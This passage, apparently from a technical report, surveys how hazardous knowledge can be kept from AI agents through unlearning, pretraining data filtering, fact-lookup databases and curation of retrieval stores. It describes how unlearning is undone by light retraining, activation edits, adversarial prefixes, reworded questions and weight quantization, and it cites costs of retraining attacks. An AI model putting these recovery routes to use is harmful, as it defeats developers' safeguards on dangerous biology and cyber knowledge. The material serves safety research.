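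Łucki and colleagues found that recovering unlearned knowledge could take very little effort. RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%. Retraining on ten examples from the retain set, which by design contained none of the hazardous material, raised it to 61.6%. After retraining, accuracy was 52.7% for the NPO model and 57.0% for a model that had only learned to refuse. By this test, NPO suppressed the knowledge somewhat better than refusal training did, and RMU did worse than either. The researchers also restored the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7% without retraining, by removing certain directions from its activations as it ran.

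Most of these techniques require access to the model's internals, which users of a hosted service don't have. Łucki and colleagues used that access to compose a string of text that raised RMU's accuracy to 53.9% when placed before the question. This result is more worrying for a curator because using the string only requires adding text to the context, which an agent's store does. They did not test whether such a string would work from inside a retrieved document.

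Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, described completely removing a dangerous capability as ideal but said this had "so far remained elusive technically". Hiding knowledge may still be enough in some settings, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. Users who can neither see nor change the weights can't retrain the model to recover hidden knowledge. If users can download the model, though, a curator should treat its closed-book score from before unlearning as the minimum it is really capable of.

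### Rewording the question

Users who can only type prompts can still recover some unlearned knowledge. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, had models unlearn facts about 200 famous people, then asked for the same facts in different formats and measured how far the probability of the correct answer had dropped. For a model trained to reply "I don't know", the probability fell by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only 5% on multiple-choice questions.

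Gradient ascent, which used running text instead of questions, did better on fill-in-the-blank sentences, with a drop of 49%, but the drop on multiple choice was only 20%. Ye and colleagues explain that training had made the model less likely to write "1947" after a question about Stephen King's birth, but no less likely to write "A" when "1947" was option A.

An agent routinely changes the form of questions when it fills in tables, picks items from lists or breaks a request into smaller ones, so it may get past this kind of unlearning without anybody intending it. Someone who controls only the store can account for this by running the closed-book test in several formats and taking the score furthest above chance. For developers, Ye and colleagues propose editing the weights so that the model treats one concept as another, such as Stephen King as Donald Trump. They report that this carries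 over to other formats much better. However, the edit changes which concept the model links to the name, and the facts about King may still be in the weights.

### Retraining by accident

Companies often retrain a model on their own records to adapt it to their work. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, show that this can bring back unlearned facts even when the new data is unrelated to them. They made a model unlearn the names of certain fictitious authors, using questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They then retrained it on one of two kinds of harmless text. Other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, had little effect, but questions in the same form about different authors' names brought the unlearned names back. In one case this took a few updates, and the same number of updates on facts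 about the original authors recovered nothing.

The reason seems to be that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and did less to the name that followed. Once retraining restored the phrase, the name came back too. In another test, on a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, retraining on even the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" recovered about as much as retraining on descriptions of Harry Potter.

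Retraining a model on personnel files in a fixed template could undo a developer's unlearning if the forget set used similar sentences. A company that screens its training data by topic would miss this risk. The curator of a knowledge store may have no say over such retraining but can repeat the closed-book test each time it happens.

Yoon and colleagues also improved unlearning by first having another model paraphrase the forget questions into many different sentence structures. Because there was no single phrase to suppress, training had to act on the names themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, no names returned during retraining, and the model kept more of its knowledge about the other authors.

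### Compressing the weights

Operators commonly compress a model to make it cheaper to run, usually by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of allowed values. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. As *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains, if this happens to a large share of the weights that unlearning changed, the compressed model can behave more like the original and regain some of the suppressed knowledge.

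Compressing a model can restore much of the knowledge it had unlearned. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), models that had unlearned a collection of news articles kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of them at full precision, but about 54% after compression to 4 bits per weight. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery above 80% in some settings. This can happen without an attack, and the operator may not know that it has.

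Several methods survive compression better, mostly by making the weight changes large enough that rounding doesn't erase them. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and concentrate the unlearning in a small set of added ones. *QUAIL* adds a penalty during training when the unlearned model's outputs stay too close to the original's. The forgetting in *KUDA* (2026) mostly survived 8-bit and 4-bit compression, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. The redirection method of Turani and colleagues leaves the weights unchanged, so there are no changes for rounding to erase, and they compute its directions from the compressed model itself.

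A developer's published unlearning results may describe a different model from the one an agent uses. The curator has to test the version the agent uses, and test it again if the provider changes how it serves the model.

### How far unlearning has improved

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why retraining works so well. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along the few shared directions, and these are also the easiest for retraining to restore. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change along direction k that retraining reverses:

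recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is how much activations vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. If c σ_k² T is 3 for a shared direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

They therefore modified the loss to ignore the shared directions and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B using Deeb and Roger's test. In the table, MCU is the new technique, and CIR is an earlier one that removes the shared directions from each training update. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values.

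| Method | WMDP-Cyber after unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The last row is a real improvement on the 2024 results, as retraining recovered less than 6 points and general knowledge hardly declined. But the new technique did almost nothing for RMU on its own, so the improvement came from the combination. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some facts would not expose the others.

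Other recent results are mixed. *BLADE* (2026) scored far better than its competitors at forgetting one small set of fictitious authors, but its performance dropped when its developers retrained the model on the forgotten material. Such retraining is a harsher test because it teaches the facts again, so the result is weaker evidence about whether they were still in the weights. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted the same kind of retraining better than gradient ascent or NPO did, but not as well as a model trained without the material. That last comparison favors filtering the training data.

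Someone who controls only the store cannot apply any of these methods, but can choose between models and decide where curation is worthwhile. If the model gives a fact in any format of the closed-book test, deleting the document that contains it will mostly inconvenience honest users. If the model stays at chance in every format, the document may be the agent's only source apart from its tools, so withholding it could meaningfully limit what the agent can do. Unlearned facts fall in between, because the curator can count on their absence only while the provider keeps the weights private and the served version keeps passing the test.

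## Keeping facts out of the weights

A developer can avoid having to make a model unlearn facts by keeping it from learning them. The developer can remove the relevant text before training, or train the model to look facts up in a database instead of memorizing them. Both methods aim to lower R(∅), the agent's score with no store and no tools, so that the agent's knowledge depends more on its store. Only people who train models can use these methods, but a curator may be able to choose a model built this way.

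### A filter for hazardous biology

Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so checking every document carefully would take a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues therefore built a two-stage filter. The first stage checks every document using little compute, and the second uses more to check the few that look suspicious.

The first stage is a blocklist. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted key terms from 24,453 documents that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected as examples of material to forget. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. The second stage is a classifier, a small model trained to sort text. It has to distinguish a paper on making viruses more infectious from advice on washing vegetables, even though both may contain a word like "pathogen". O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 examples,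 including documents that experts had labeled. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, when developers add more specialized and higher-quality text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. The strong filter must have removed a lot of harmless biology, which they accepted because they preferred removing too much to missing something.

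They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in the final phase. They used a little of the filtered data twice so that every model trained on the same amount of text. By the end, the unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP-Bio, so it had learned some of the knowledge that filtering was meant to keep out.

### What filtered models know without a store

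Some of that 50% may have been test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, which has 1,076 questions, the evaluator measures how probable the model finds each answer separately, so the model never sees the options together.

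On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they scored below the unfiltered model, but a model treated with circuit breaking scored lower still. Circuit breaking was also the better defense when the prompt included 16 solved questions as examples. Combining the two methods protected against such prompts, so a developer has reason to use both. Tests of common sense, reading comprehension and the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology and closely related fields showed no apparent loss. But these models were weak for their size, and standard tests could miss damage that would matter in a stronger model.

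O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, rather than only withholding the facts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with errors in them and added the rewritten versions to the final phase of training. This was not clearly better than filtering, and training a filtered model on the false documents often raised its test score. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test questions.

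Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. They report this as a 33% reduction, which measures how much of the model's margin over guessing disappeared:

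1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The filtered model answered about three fewer questions per hundred correctly. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and two-thirds of it remained after filtering. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. A stricter threshold would probably have removed more, but Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly damages knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

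Chen and colleagues' work on classifiers may be more useful than their headline figure. They compared several on test documents written by language models, scoring each from 0 to 1, with missed harmful text and false alarms both lowering the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a set of written rules, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. The larger model was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used the smaller one. When they added the larger model as a second step, the language model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained with no filter. They think that real training documents may have differed too much from the artificial ones. Developers should therefore judge a filter by what the resulting language model knows rather than by the classifier's score.

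### Filtering words instead of documents

Both of these filters keep or discard whole documents, which is a problem when a long harmless article contains three hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford point out that models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

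One version, called loss masking, leaves the medical words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other, called removal, also skips that training, and it replaces each medical word with a placeholder, which keeps the word out of the model's input. Removal makes some sentences incoherent, but it worked better.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured each filter's effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about 1/30 of the original amount with document filtering and less than 1/7,000 with token removal. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster as they grew.

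The gap between 30 and 7,000 overstates the practical difference. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance. The difference was clearer when the models answered health questions in their own words. Token removal cut the rate of correct answers to about a tenth of what it was without a filter, and document filtering had a milder effect.

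Token filtering needs accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text. The model then loses more harmless knowledge too, although larger models can relearn much of it from the remaining text.

### How much retraining a filter withstands

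Łucki and colleagues needed only ten harmless examples to bring back most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, because it was still in the weights. Such knowledge ought to be harder to add to a model trained on filtered data, since whoever retrains the model has to teach it the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by retraining their models on the same hazardous documents that had supplied the blocklist, in two passes totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as earlier safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, which suggests that they had little hidden knowledge to recover. However, directly altering the filtered models' activations raised their multiple-choice scores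 a surprising amount. The same attack failed when the models could not compare the options, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it brought out test-taking tricks rather than knowledge of biology.

They doubt that withstanding 10,000 steps of retraining is enough. Anybody able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect finding good training text to be harder. The WMDP tests and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and those are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. But they say nobody knows how much effort a truly dangerous collection would take, or how well retraining on it would work.

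In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use the running times that O'Brien and colleagues reported to estimate that one such retraining run takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs around $50 in computing. This assumes that the attacker already has the text.

Other tests make filtering look less durable. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The model with token removal needed 13 times as much as a model treated with RMU, but the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. *DETER* used the same kind of test and added a second defense, called suppression. The developer first removes the most medical fifth of the training text, then, after every 50 ordinary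 training steps, takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The results below are for models with about a billion parameters.

| Method | Medical text needed to match an unfiltered model | Compared with document filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1.0× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5× |
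| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 20.4× |

Suppression helped far more than applying RMU afterwards, and its advantage over plain filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's training text. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering also disappeared by the end of a longer round of retraining.

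These amounts are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the 305 million tokens in the biology experiment. The difference probably comes largely from what each test counts as recovery, since predicting text is easier than answering precise questions. The test that uses questions is more relevant to a curator who wants to withhold precise facts.

Maiwald and colleagues tested a case in which the data left out of training is easy to get. Protein language models read sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Some developers leave viruses out of the training data to make the models less useful for designing dangerous ones. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of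 viral mutations and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged.

Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose steeply with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But most of these sequences are public, so an attacker could find them without the difficulty that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on.

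They also retrained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. This closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same retraining, so the filter still made a difference. But a company that adapts a filtered model to related work may restore some of the ability that filtering removed.

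Users of a hosted agent usually cannot retrain it, so its score without documents to consult matters more for them than the cost of retraining. They can still get around the filter by giving the agent the text that was removed.

### Training a model to look facts up

Filtering the training data keeps the model from learning about a subject at all. A developer who wants the model to have the facts, but wants the option of removing them later, can store them in a database from the start.

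SILO (2023) was an early step in this direction. To reduce legal risk, its developers left certain sources out of training and put them in a separate datastore that the model could search. According to *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), SILO showed that a model can still predict text competitively this way if its retrieval is good. SILO separates knowledge by source, while Zhao and colleagues separate it by fact, within each sentence. They first called their systems Large Memory Language Models, but the published version of the paper (2026) replaces "Large" with "Limited" in the title. The new name suits curation better because the aim is for the weights to remember less.

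They define a fact as a triplet:

(entity, relation) → value

For the invented novelist, one triplet would be (Ines Marrow, birth year) → 1961. Before training, an annotating model goes through the text and inserts a database lookup just before each such value. "Ines Marrow was born in 1961" becomes "Ines Marrow was born in", followed by a query for Marrow's birth year, the database's answer, "1961", and then the original "1961". The training loss is

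L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₍<t₎), summed over every position t outside the database's answers

where xₜ is the token at position t and x₍<t₎ is the text before it. (The sum also leaves out the marker that closes each lookup.) This is ordinary training except for the positions that it skips. The model learns to write the query, because the query counts toward the loss. It also learns to write the second "1961", but it can do that by copying the answer just before it. It never has to produce the year from memory, so training gives it little reason to store the year in its weights.

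The annotation takes three steps. First, GPT-4o marks the facts in a small set of passages. Because GPT-4o processes the whole passage at once, some of its lookups are hard to predict from the preceding text, which is all a model has when writing from left to right. A second model discards those lookups. A third model, with 8 billion parameters, is trained on the remaining examples and marks the full training set, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The marked values form a database of 54.6 million triplets about 9.5 million entities.

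When the trained model writes a query, the software pauses the model and searches for the entry closest in meaning, so the wording need not match exactly. If no entry is similar enough, the software returns "unknown". Otherwise it inserts that entry's value, and the model continues writing.

### How accurate these models are

Zhao and colleagues trained four such models, with 124 million to 382 million parameters, and an ordinary version of each on the same text. In one test, the models wrote short biographies, which were scored by the percentage of statements that a trusted source supports. In the other, they completed 11,615 short factual statements, and an answer counted as correct if the right word was among the first five words the model wrote.

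With its database, the largest model scored 31.9% on biographies, compared with 14.0% for its ordinary version and 34.0% for Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. On the short statements, the model with a database scored 58.1%, its ordinary version 52.0% and Llama 2 60.5%. The comparison with Llama 2 somewhat favors the small models, because they trained only on Wikipedia and the tests suit that training. The ordinary versions are a fair comparison, and the database improved both scores for all four models. On five tests of language understanding, the models with a database did about as well as the ordinary ones, but all of them scored only a few points above chance, so those tests could easily have missed a difference.

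Ordinary retrieval is an alternative to the database. Zhao and colleagues gave a standard GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters the four most relevant passages from Wikipedia. It did worse than their own model of that size on biographies (20.1% against 23.9%) but better on the short statements (75.8% against 58.7%). A developer interested only in accuracy might therefore prefer ordinary retrieval. The reason to use the database is that deleting an entry should remove the fact from the system, because the weights should not also contain it.

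### Deleting an entry

To test deletion, the researchers used the benchmark of 200 fictitious authors on which Lin and colleagues based AUBench. They took an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, trained it to use lookups and then trained it on the fictitious authors with every fact marked. To make it forget 5% of the question set, or ten authors, they deleted those authors' entries from the database without changing the weights.

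The standard measure for this benchmark is a statistical test that compares the resulting model with one that never trained on the ten authors. A p-value above 0.05 means the test cannot distinguish the two. Deleting the entries gave a p-value above 0.05, and the model remained as good as before on the other authors and on general facts. NPO, the strongest unlearning method in the comparison, made the model worse at both. Deletion is also instant, and an administrator can reverse it by restoring the entries.

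However, the test was about as favorable as it could be. Llama could not have learned about the invented authors in its original training, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the database contained every fact about them. Llama's weights would already contain whatever it had learned about a real person before anyone marked the facts. To get the full benefit, a developer has to train the model with marked facts from the beginning. Even then, a p-value above 0.05 shows only that one test found no difference. A stricter check would be to retrain the model on some of the deleted facts and see whether the others come back, as Deeb and Roger did.

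### What the weights still contain

Zhao and colleagues also switched off the database for the four models they had trained from scratch, which is the kind of closed-book test a curator would run.

| Model | Test | Ordinary version | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 124 million | Biographies | 10.7 | 20.6 | 14.9 |
| | Short statements | 41.2 | 54.6 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 style, 176 million | Biographies | 10.1 | 30.6 | 11.3 |
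| | Short statements | 46.3 | 54.1 | 34.9 |
| GPT-2 style, 355 million | Biographies | 14.4 | 23.9 | 10.4 |
| | Short statements | 44.9 | 58.7 | 36.4 |
| Llama 2 style, 382 million | Biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| | Short statements | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |

Zhao and colleagues take the large drop from "on" to "off" as evidence that the models look facts up instead of memorizing them. For curation, the comparison between "off" and the ordinary version matters more, because it shows how much less the weights contain. On short statements, the scores without the database were only 19% to 26% below those of the ordinary models. On biographies, two of the four models did slightly better without their database than the ordinary versions did.

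Some of these correct answers must be guesses. One statement gives a man's name and year of birth and says he is Indian, and a model that had never heard of him could still guess "actor" for the missing word. Other correct answers probably come from facts that the annotating model failed to mark, which the main model then learned as it would in ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues tracked the loss on the database's answers while training on the fictitious authors, and it stayed high, as expected if the model was not memorizing them. They acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. Without a chance score for these tests, we can't tell how much of the remaining performance is memory, so a curator should not assume that R(∅) is near zero for such a model.

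### What has to be decided before training

The database works for facts that fit into a triplet, such as a date, a birthplace or the name of the person who reads the logs. A laboratory protocol doesn't fit, because its steps depend on one another and much of its value lies in explanations of what to do when something goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues considered storing knowledge as questions and answers instead, but were concerned that the annotating model would invent facts. So far, the method covers only the simplest knowledge that a curator might want to withhold. It also makes training and use more expensive, because every lookup adds tokens.

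Filtering can remove a whole protocol, since the filter only has to recognize the subject. It is less effective against skills that a model could learn from permitted text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that passes a filter. Filtering also works poorly against dispositions, which don't require precise knowledge.

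Neither method has been publicly tested on a model near the size of today's best. The largest filtered model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch with a database had 382 million. In the studies that compared model sizes, filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses.

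Filtering takes little compute, but it only works through a new training run. If a developer discovers after training that a subject is dangerous, they must either use unlearning, with its weaknesses, or train again. Filtering out too much is easier to fix. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, so a developer can add a subject back fairly efficiently and offer the resulting model only to trusted users. A developer who is unsure about a subject therefore has a reason to leave it out at first.

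Another technique, described by Maiwald and colleagues, lets the developer postpone part of the decision. During training, the developer confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small, known part of the weights, and can cut that part out before release. A single training run then yields one model with the knowledge and one without. The developer still has to choose the subject in advance. With a fact database, the developer chooses in advance only which kinds of fact to mark, and a curator can decide about each fact at any time.

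Few curators have such models to choose from, and developers often say little about what they have filtered. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text, but leaves filters aimed at individual harms for future training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer removed. Even when a developer says that training data was "filtered for safety", a curator should still give the model the closed-book test on the exact material they plan to withhold.

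## Choosing which documents an agent can retrieve

To withhold a fact that the model can't produce in the closed-book test, the curator has to keep every document that contains it out of the store. Suppose a company does not want its invoice-processing agents to know who reads the logs on Fridays. The name is in the staff rota, but probably also in meeting minutes, reminder emails and a summary that another program wrote.

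The curator's procedure has five steps:

1. List the sources that the agent can search.
2. Classify the documents in them.
3. Choose between admitting only approved material and removing listed material.
4. Delete the copies, summaries and index entries that software has made from removed documents.
5. Record where each remaining item came from.

### Listing and classifying the documents

The list should cover everything the agent's tools can reach, including sources that are easy to overlook, such as calendars, email archives and shared folders. It should also include reputable sources. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had a language model write harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer. The final set had 987 questions, including 304 about explosives and 135 about cyberattacks.

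To classify documents, a curator can copy the two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues used on training data, a keyword list followed by a trained classifier. A store is usually far smaller than a training set, so the curator can also run a large language model on every document and have people check the doubtful ones.

The curator should classify passages as well as whole documents, for the same reason that Rathi and Radford filtered single words. Retrieval software often already splits documents into passages, so removing one passage and keeping the rest takes little extra work. Whole documents still need to be classified because a procedure split into six harmless-looking passages may be dangerous as a whole.

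Classifiers can also miss harmful text on particular subjects. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three harmful-text classifiers on the same set of model answers. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and scams, while the other two flagged 14.8% and 16.2%. On explosives, ShieldGemma flagged the most. A curator who relies on one classifier could therefore miss nearly all the harmful documents on a subject, so it is safer to use several and review whatever any of them flags.

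### Approving documents or removing them

An approval rule admits a document to the knowledge store only after somebody has approved it, while a removal rule admits every document that doesn't match a list of forbidden material.

Mistakes are easier to notice under the approval rule, because they usually leave out something useful and users find that the agent can't answer their questions. A mistake under the removal rule leaves something dangerous in the store, and nobody may notice until someone uses it. The approval rule also keeps out dangerous subjects that the curator never thought of.

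Every document takes work to approve, and a store of news or customer messages changes too fast for approval to suit it. Users tired of waiting may also paste documents into the agent's context. Removing only forbidden documents takes less work and keeps the store more complete, but it requires a list of forbidden material. That list is itself sensitive and has to be kept where the agent can't search.

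An agent that processes invoices needs only a few kinds of document, so approving what it can retrieve is practical. For an agent that helps biologists read the literature, removing dangerous material is more realistic. Many companies could do both by approving sources and then screening the passages within them. Approving a source without screening it is not enough, as the questions drawn from Wikipedia show.

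### Deleting what software made from a document

Deleting an original document does not delete the copies and summaries made from it. To find these, the curator needs a record of who added each item, when, from which source, and which other items software made from it. To remove a document completely, the curator uses that record to find and delete the passages cut from it, their entries in the search index, saved search results, summaries, and any lessons the agent wrote after reading it.

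Removing a forbidden document's index entries first is sensible because search then immediately stops returning its passages. If a summary covers ten documents and one is forbidden, the summary needs to be rewritten from the other nine. Backups also need attention, because restoring one brings back everything deleted since it was made.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging who read or changed data, when and how, with cryptographic signatures to prevent tampering. The paper adds that such logs work only if every tool and storage system keeps them consistently, and that institutions often resist this because of the paperwork. The alternative is to search for leftover copies by their content, but that relies on the same classifiers that may have missed them the first time.

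### Why one surviving copy matters

Suppose the name of the Friday reader appears in m documents and the filter catches each of them with probability 0.95. If the filter's mistakes are independent, it catches all of them with probability 0.95ᵐ, so

P(at least one survives) = 1 − 0.95ᵐ

If a filter misses one in 20 dangerous documents, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 5% when it screens one such document and 64% when it screens twenty. To bring the chance for twenty down to 5%, the filter would have to miss no more than about one in 390.

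The same filter would work much better on training data. On average it leaves one of the twenty documents, and a model usually needs many exposures to learn a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models with 360 million parameters trained on text that included invented facts, each repeated a set number of times. Scores on questions about those facts rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and leveled off at around 1,000. A fact would have to appear in about 6,000 documents for 300 copies to remain after a 95% filter. Larger models probably need fewer exposures, but *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it.

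Search software, by contrast, is built to find one relevant passage among millions. Removing the other nineteen documents may make the remaining one easier to find, because fewer passages compete with it. The search could still miss it, but an agent can reword its query and try again. If the agent finds each remaining document with probability 0.9 rather than with certainty, the chance that it retrieves the fact falls only from 64% to 60%.

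The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the filter's mistakes are independent. If all twenty documents are copies of one reminder email, the filter catches all of them or none, and the chance that any survive is 5%. Real collections probably fall somewhere between 5% and 64%, because they contain both near-identical copies and separately written texts. In theory the figure could reach 100%, if the filter always missed exactly one of the twenty. Correlated mistakes do more harm in training data, because when the filter fails, all twenty copies survive.

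A filter that works well on average can also miss most of the dangerous documents on a particular topic. One that catches 95% of dangerous documents overall might catch almost none about fraud, in which case the calculation for a fact about fraud should use a much lower number than 0.95. Curators can check for this by searching the filtered store for the fact in many wordings, as a user would, whereas developers have no equally direct way to search a model's weights.

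### Opening documents to some users only

If only some users are a concern, a company doesn't have to remove a document for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest opening dual-use documents only to trusted users. A company could do this by labeling each passage with who may read it and having the search software check the label before returning the passage. Instructing the model not to reveal restricted passages is weaker, because the text is already in the context and stays secret only if the model complies.

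AI companies already vet users in a similar way. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organizations to apply to use its main models for biology. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution. The terms limit them to approved uses, ask for controls against misuse by insiders, and require them to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, a more capable biology model, more tightly, and its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes opening that model to vetted developers and selected government partners. These programs control access to models, but a company could use the same vetting for a document store.

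Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting new data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much the data could help an AI model learn dangerous abilities.

| Level | Example | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Genomes of viruses that infect animals or plants | Users with managed access |
| 2 | Measurements of which species an animal virus can infect | Users with an accredited identity |
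| 3 | Measurements of how human viruses spread or evade immunity | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | Data on virus variants that are more dangerous than known strains | Users who pass screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", bringing their code to the data instead of taking the data away. Only results that pass a check can leave. An agent could work the same way, reading restricted documents in a sealed system and releasing only answers that pass a check. But an answer can contain the fact the curator wants to protect, so security would depend mostly on the check.

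The scheme covers data for training biological models, and Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories preliminary. *BioTIER* (2026) divides biological content for language models similarly. Models would refuse to discuss some of it with almost anyone, discuss some only with verified scientists under institutional oversight, and discuss the rest freely. According to the paper, nobody has yet systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity.

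*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues for checking users because checking content works poorly in biology, where nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. That argument is weaker for written documents, which people can at least read. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) adds that providers can check users less strictly when they reach a tool through a hosted service, because the provider can monitor its use. By the same reasoning, people who can only question an agent about a document need less vetting than people who can download it.

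Vetting can also shut out people with good reasons for access. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees controlling access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to decide, and that scientists find some of their decisions arbitrary. They recommend guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal, and lifting restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Trusted users can also misuse their access or lose their passwords. To catch this, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest planting decoy data that an ordinary user would have no reason to open. In an agent's store, however, the agent could retrieve a decoy and use it in an answer to an honest user.

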